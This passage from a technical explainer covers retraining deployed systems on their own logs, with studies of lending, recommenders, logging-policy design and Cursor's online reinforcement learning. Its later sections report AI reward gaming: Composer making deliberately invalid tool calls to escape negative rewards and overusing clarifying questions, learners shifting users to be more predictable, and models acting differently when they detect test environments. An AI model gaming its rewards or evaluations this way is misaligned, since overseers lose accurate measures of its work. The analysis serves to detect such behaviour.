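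The lender can narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants. If an accepted applicant has a 60% chance, a rejected applicant one unit away must have a chance between 45% and 75%. Every applicant whom any past model accepted can tighten this range. However, a lender that accepts strictly by threshold can't learn the 15-point figure from its own accepted loans. It needs outside knowledge, or it needs to accept a small group of applicants at random.

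The lending experiment simulated 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, using credit scores based on FICO data. After each round, scores rose for people likely to repay and fell for people unlikely to repay. Both changes were larger for people the model had rated highly. The training objective also penalised differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants. The paper compared robust retraining with training on accepted cases only, with three other published methods, and with retraining on every outcome.

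Robust retraining came closest to the version with all outcomes. Its lower and upper limits for rejected applicants quickly narrowed to about 10 points apart and ended at roughly 16% and 24%. Reusing data from earlier deployments did almost exactly as badly as training on accepted cases only, because the older data came from the same kind of threshold and also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants. A doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because people below the threshold had no chance of acceptance.

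These results assume that the lender knows the figure of 0.15 and that the model doesn't change anyone's chance of repaying at a given credit score. Setting the figure 50% too low or too high moved the final distance from 0.21 to between 0.16 and 0.28, but the average loss stayed at 0.336. Setting it too low narrows the limits and can make them invalid, yet this gave the smallest distance.

### Do recommenders make their users more alike?

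Retraining can also change people's behavior without changing their preferences. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated groups of 100 users with fixed preferences. New items appeared at every step, and each user chose one item, influenced by their own taste and the item's position in a recommended list. The list came from one of several common algorithms, from random selection, or from an ideal system given how much each user would enjoy each item.

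To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the one the algorithm rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. Because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, the researchers looked at the difference between this score and the same pair's score under the ideal system.

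When the algorithms trained only once, users became slightly more similar to each other than was ideal, then returned to the ideal level. When the algorithms retrained at every step, all except random choice pushed similarity above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in users' enjoyment of their items. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those who had become most like their neighbours.

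Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months reproducing this simulation and found that its conclusion depended on one line of code, which pairs users. They had at first paired users by their true preferences, which stay fixed, while the original simulation used the algorithm's changing estimates of those preferences. Pairing by true preferences, they found that two of the main algorithms (matrix factorisation and content filtering) made users less alike than the ideal system did, but every algorithm made users more alike when they switched to the original pairing.

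Both results can be true. An algorithm may treat two people with different tastes as nearly identical and show them the same items, and also fail to bring together people who have similar tastes. The original measure detects the first error and the new one detects the second. Chaney and colleagues also compared randomly paired users, which avoids the choice between the two measures. Every algorithm except random choice made users more alike than the ideal system did, so the general finding has some support beyond the disputed pairs.

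More recent simulations start from real purchases. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people, with products grouped into 1,561 categories. They simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month, and varied how often people followed its recommendations instead of choosing for themselves.

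By the end, people who always followed recommendations spread their purchases more evenly over categories than people who never did. Inequality within a person's purchases was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the algorithm. For most algorithms, however, total demand became more concentrated on popular categories, which can happen when people branch out into the same ones. LightGCN, which learns from a network of users and items, was the most extreme case. It recommended only the 20 most popular categories and more than doubled the average similarity between users. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate algorithm, reduced similarity by up to a third and left overall concentration about the same.

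The same team qualified the first of these findings a few months later in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added music listening data and followed each simulated population over time. With the share of recommended choices held fixed, individual diversity fell steadily under every algorithm, a decline that a comparison made only at the end of a simulation can't show. People who follow recommendations more often may have more varied purchases at any given date, but their purchases still become less varied from one year to the next.

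These models assume that people who ignore the recommendations draw 40% of their options from globally popular items and another 40% from their own past purchases. This assumption may cause some of the narrowing. The 2025 study cites an experiment at an online retailer that also found that individual diversity rose and collective diversity fell, but the later study describes the experimental evidence as conflicting.

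### When changing the users improves the score

A performatively optimal policy gets credit for every change it causes that raises its reward. This is desirable if the reward measures what the team wants. But if the reward is the accuracy of click predictions, the policy can raise it by making users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner will respond to such an incentive even though its designers meant it to ignore its effect on future data.

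They built two simple tests. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. When the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round and reduces it by 1 in the next.

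The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In a game used by Krueger and colleagues, defecting always earns half a point more in immediate reward than cooperating, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor is set to zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward and defect. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it shows that the agent has learned to improve its own future conditions.

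Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. Adding *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, changed the result. Each copy still ignored the future, but copies that happened to improve their own conditions scored higher and were kept. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. A different outer training loop, which adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over several steps, had the same effect.

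Q-learning failed the second test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The cause is a form of confounding that can also occur in a log from several versions of an agent. Suppose half of the records come from a version that cooperates 95% of the time and half from one that defects 95% of the time, and the log omits the previous move. Most cooperative moves then follow cooperation, and most defections follow defection. Cooperating averages about −0.10 and defecting about −0.41, so cooperating looks better, although it scores half a point less in every situation. Weighting the records by the recorded propensities restores the correct difference.

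Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. When recommenders were equally accurate, those with population-based training caused more change only if their accuracy exceeded 60%, perhaps because less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

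The researchers built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it can't show how large they are on real platforms, but it does show that changing the training procedure can increase them even if the reward stays the same. Offline training normally hides the incentive, because the learner can't change a fixed log. But a team that trains several versions offline, launches them and keeps whichever scores best in live use selects them much as population-based training does. If the test runs long enough for a version to change its users, the team may unintentionally favour versions that make users easier to satisfy or predict.

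The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so if one learner makes its users more predictable, another gets the benefit. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. However, with ten learners and replacement at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

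## Planning deployments so that the next log is useful

A team that keeps retraining can choose what goes into its next log, even though it can't change the old ones. Gaps such as missing actions, missing outcomes and users who have only experienced one policy are often impossible to repair later, but the team can prevent many of them by planning each launch partly as an experiment.

### How much randomness to keep

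If the support team launches "always ask", the next log will contain no direct answers. If the success rate then drops, nobody will be able to tell whether users have tired of the questions or the requests have become harder. The team can avoid this by answering directly on a random 5% of requests. At the old success rates of 80% for questions and 50% for direct answers, the team would lose 15 resolutions per 1,000 requests (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30) and get about 50 direct answers to compare with the questions.

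Fifty cases are enough to confirm a gap of 30 percentage points, since the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. They are too few if the success rate of questions has fallen to 60% and the gap to 10 points. After 10,000 requests, with 500 direct answers, the standard error is about 2.3 points, which is small enough to confirm a 10-point gap.

The exploration rate affects how quickly the team gathers evidence more than how many resolutions it loses in doing so. Each direct answer means 0.30 fewer resolutions on average, so 500 of them mean 150 fewer, whether the team collects them from 10,000 requests at 5% or 50,000 at 1%. At 1%, though, a harmful change can go unnoticed for five times as long.

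In the first deployment of HeartSteps, a physical activity programme, the phone sent some kind of activity suggestion with probability 0.6 at each decision point, whatever the circumstances, according to Gazi and colleagues. The researchers used the log to choose features, set the next algorithm's starting assumptions and build simulators for testing it. The next two deployments ran a learning algorithm but kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1. These limits probably reduced physical activity somewhat at the time, but they made the log more useful for designing the next version.

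### Which probabilities give the best estimates?

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, from May 2026, derives the logging policy that makes an importance-weighted estimate most accurate. If the team knows the target policy π and each action's success rate μ, it should choose actions with probabilities proportional to

π(a | x) · √μ(a, x).

An action contributes more variance if the target policy takes it often. It also contributes more if it often succeeds, because each success enters the estimate multiplied by its weight, while a failure adds zero.

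In the paper's example, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other succeeds 10% of the time. To evaluate a target policy that takes the better action 90% of the time, the logging policy should take it 96% of the time. If the target policy takes the better action only 10% of the time, the logging policy should take it 25% of the time. In this second case, the logging policy earns 0.30 per decision, compared with 0.18 for the target policy, and the resulting estimate has 24% less variance than one from running the target policy itself.

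The team still has to trade reward against precision. If it protected users by taking the better action 90% of the time, it would earn 0.82 per decision but need about seven times as many records to evaluate the second policy with the same precision.

The best design depends on what the team knows before launch.

| Known before launch | Best logging policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every action equally often |
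| Success rates | Every action, with better ones more often |
| The target policy | The target policy itself |
| Both | The formula above |
| Success rates and several possible target policies | The same formula, with √E[π²] in place of π |

The first three designs guard against the worst case, which can waste a lot of data when there are many actions. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that chose among the best ten, 1,000 records from a log of the ten items that seemed best were as informative as 100,000 from a uniformly random log.

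If the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the best policy to run under the formula is the target policy itself. Running "always ask" is therefore the best way to measure it, but leaves the team with nothing to compare it with. If the team is equally likely to need to evaluate "always ask" or "always answer directly", the last row of the table gives a log with 56% questions.

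Estimated success rates contain errors, so the paper recommends moving them towards the average for that situation before using the formula. If a model predicts 90% for one action, the average is 50%, and the model's errors vary as much as the true rates do, the team should use 70%.

The paper also gives a propensity threshold, 1/[μ · (m + 1)], above which including an action is sure to reduce the expected squared error compared with leaving it out. Here μ is the action's success rate and m is the expected number of records in that situation. For direct answers, with μ = 50% and m = 1,000 requests, the threshold is only 0.2%.

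The evidence is limited to proofs and simulations for importance weighting. The best log for that estimator favors successful actions because failures count as zero. With a doubly robust estimator and an accurate reward model, the best log depends instead on how unpredictable each action's result is. The two actions in the example are equally unpredictable, so the target policy itself would produce the best log. The theory also assumes single decisions and users who don't react to what the policy usually does.

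### Thresholds that stop a lender from learning

A lender that accepts everyone above a fixed score has no randomness in its log. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated such a lender with FICO credit scores. The lender needed at least 70% of its loans repaid to make a profit. They tried a range of initial thresholds between 500 and 800. For each, they drew 10,000 applicants, fitted a model to the repayments of those accepted, and used it to make the next decisions.

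Initial thresholds of 650 or higher produced models that were practically useless, however much data the lender collected. Some lower thresholds led to nearly optimal decisions, so a fixed threshold doesn't always prevent learning. But a lender with no data on rejected applicants can't tell whether its own threshold is low enough.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a lender may never recover from a threshold that is too strict if its learning algorithm never accepts anyone whom the previous policy would have rejected. Algorithms that change their decisions only after errors behave this way once they predict every accepted case correctly. Repayment is usually too unpredictable for that, so the proof describes an extreme case.

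The lender can fix this by giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. With enough data, it can then reweight the accepted cases and come as close as it likes to the best policy. It can still accept everyone it expects to be profitable and randomise only among the rest.

Accepting a few applicants at random from those it would otherwise reject can cost a lender little. In the model used by Kilbertus and colleagues, a repaid loan earns 0.3 units and a default loses 0.7. If the lender believes that 1,000 rejected applicants each have a 60% chance of repaying, it expects to lose 5 units by accepting 50 of them at random. If 80% of the group would in fact repay, accepting all 1,000 would earn 100 units. In criminal justice, exploring can lead to a new crime or an unnecessary detention, and Kilbertus and colleagues consider releasing defendants by coin flip unacceptable.

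### Holdouts and staged releases

When the support assistant answers a random 5% of requests directly, those answers go to people who are used to being asked questions. Comparing the two actions shows which works better for such users, but not whether they would have been better off with the old assistant. To find that out, the team needs a *randomised holdout*, a random group of users who stay on the old policy for months. A 5% holdout initially reduces resolutions per request by 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.53) = 0.0135. If users tire of the questions and the new policy's success rate settles at 60%, the reduction shrinks to 0.0035.

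A *staged release* gives a new policy to more and more users. It can also show how users react to different rates of questions, which was missing from the old log. The team could randomly assign users to four groups, each with a different rate, and wait for their reactions to settle. Here are some invented results, which assume that direct answers still succeed 50% of the time.

| Share of requests that get a question | Success rate of questions | Overall success rate |
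|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 53% |
| 40% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 67% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

Asking 70% of the time works better than always asking, although questions succeed more often than direct answers in every group. Ordinary retraining would miss this, as it did with the free tips and sales offers. The groups must run at the same time, or a change of season could look like a reaction to the questions.

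Random groups don't work well when users compete with or influence each other. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, studied minimum prices in online advertising auctions, where advertisers spend a shared budget across many auctions. Their best candidate policy raised revenue by 47.7% in a replay of old auctions and by 43.9% on later data. Several simpler decision rules would have led to an immediate launch.

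Shekhar and Howard use a procedure to decide whether to launch a policy, validate it online, hold it back or redesign it. The result was online validation, because the log lacked propensities and the replay assumed that advertisers would keep bidding as before. They recommend *shadow logging*, in which a team records what the new policy would do without acting on it, followed by a *switchback test*, in which the whole market alternates between the old and new policies. They report no live test, so it is unknown how much of the gain would have survived one. Switchback tests also measure slow reactions poorly, because users carry habits from one period into the next.

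### Simulators and branches

Simulators can estimate the outcomes of actions too risky to try on people. Gazi and colleagues describe JITAI-Twin, a framework for health programmes in which data from each deployment update a simulator that helps choose the next algorithm. The simulator still has to extrapolate wherever no deployment has tried an action. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then behaves differently than it does in production.

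Some environments can return exactly to an earlier state, which makes it possible to try the actions that an agent didn't take. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use software tools and talk to a simulated user. They saved the environment at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each available type of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that type of action for one turn, then let it finish the task normally. This produced 3,115 outcomes, scored as

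success − cost of the interaction − critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

They trained a small model, the controller, to predict these outcomes and choose the agent's next type of action. Training it to rank the actions at each decision point, as well as to predict their outcomes, raised the average score of its choices by 0.031. But the controller scored only 0.009 higher than always taking the best single action, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero once they allowed for similarities between related tasks.

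When the controller directed complete tasks, it intervened at 93% of decisions and lowered the agent's benchmark score by 0.071. Each branch had tested one forced action followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so the data contained no episodes with repeated interventions. Liu and colleagues then returned control to the agent after the controller proposed the same type of action three times in a row. Interventions fell to 23% of decisions, and the score rose to 0.034 above the unassisted agent's.

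On 89 new families of tasks, the gains were 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The intervals for the two smaller agents included zero, and a fixed schedule of interventions may have worked equally well. Critical errors also became more common in every evaluation that reported them, so the higher scores don't mean the agents were safer.

Running one branch per action gives only weak evidence of which action is best. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points over three runs. The support assistant's success rates show why. With one branch per action, asking wins 40% of the time, answering directly wins 10%, and they tie otherwise. With ten branches per action, answering directly wins only about 4% of the time.

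Branching suits code, databases and simulated conversations, but it can't restore a real user's patience.

### How Cursor trains on its users' reactions

Cursor's posts describe two products that treat every deployment as data collection. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simple version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

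0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's Tab model learns by the *policy gradient* method, which makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. In its basic form, the method requires data from the current version of the model, so every update makes the earlier data outdated. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The tandem experiments also showed the value of an agent's own data, though on a much smaller scale.

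The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. However, the log has selective labels because it doesn't record whether users would have accepted the suggestions that Tab withheld.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, goes through a similar cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. Jackson and colleagues warn that the reward is noisy even with fresh data, so training needs large batches.

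They report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor collected its data. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards.

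This can mislead a team. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 500 easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 500 hard ones with a 20% success rate. A success earns 1 and a failure −1, so a hard task has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded attempt effectively earns 0. If the model makes a broken call on every hard task, the overall success rate in the filtered log rises from 55% to 90%, but users see it fall from 55% to 45%. Cursor solved this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

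Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions because of a quirk in its reward. Cursor wanted the model to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward kept encouraging questions however rarely the model edited. Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring the rate of edits.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further checks in the next model's training, which used simulated coding sessions. One test measures whether the model edits code when it should only answer a question, and another measures how it handles ambiguous requests. During training, the team noticed the model writing long reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor can copy a coding environment mid-task, so branching would be technically possible there.

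### What a company's own account can establish

The reported failures are credible because Cursor had little reason to invent them and each has a clear mechanism. They show that a deployed model can learn to exploit a filter or a gap in its reward, but they don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

The A/B results are harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, confidence intervals or test duration, or say whether the percentages are relative changes. Faster responses might explain some of the drop in complaints. The first two measures also depend on users' reactions, which are the kind of signal the training rewards, so they can't fully show whether the code itself was better.

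Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. But this improvement can't be credited to learning from users, because Cursor also gave Composer 2 extensive further training on code and trained it on simulated tasks.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, and that each attempt works like a bug report. But an attempt can only work that way if someone notices it. With clarifying questions, the reward itself favoured the behaviour, and only separate monitoring revealed it.

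Fast updates also make slow effects hard to trace. At five hours per version, a company could release 144 versions in a month, so if users gradually changed their habits, nobody could attribute the change to any one version. Keeping a holdout group of users on an old version would help. Later feedback may also be more informative. Jackson and colleagues expect agents on longer tasks to get feedback less often, but on complete results. Credit then becomes harder to assign, as Cursor notes in its post on Composer 2.5, whose attempts can each run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

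### A working procedure

Before launch, the team should write down which comparison the next log must support and calculate how many records it needs. Each row of the log should then include:

- the state exactly as the agent received it, and the version of the policy
- the probability of every available action and the random seed
- the action the agent chose and the one the user actually got
- the outcome, when it arrived, and the reason if it is missing
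- the user's experimental group and past exposure to each action

After launch, the team should compare the live result with the offline estimate and record the errors, which will show how far to trust the next estimate. It should compare the new policy with the holdout each week, and random actions with the usual ones over the same period. It should also compare the raw log with the filtered data, separately for each action and type of task.

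The following signs should halt retraining until someone has explained them.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| With a 5% exploration rate, fewer than about 36 or more than 64 random direct answers per 1,000 requests | Wrong propensities, or other software overriding the agent |
| One action steadily disappears while the reward rises | The reward lets the agent avoid measurable failures |
| Filters remove a growing share of records, especially on hard tasks | The agent has learned to exploit the filter |
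| The reward rises but later outcomes don't improve | The reward no longer measures what the team wants |
| The advantage over the holdout shrinks from week to week | Users are adapting to the policy |
| Live results repeatedly fall outside the offline intervals | Thin coverage, hidden confounding or a changed environment |

A single crossing of the first limits can be chance, since about one batch in 20 will fall outside them, but repeated crossings need an explanation. While retraining is halted, the team should return to the last version that passed its checks and keep that version's random exploration running. If the team switches to a deterministic policy for safety, the new log may lack the actions that would explain the problem.
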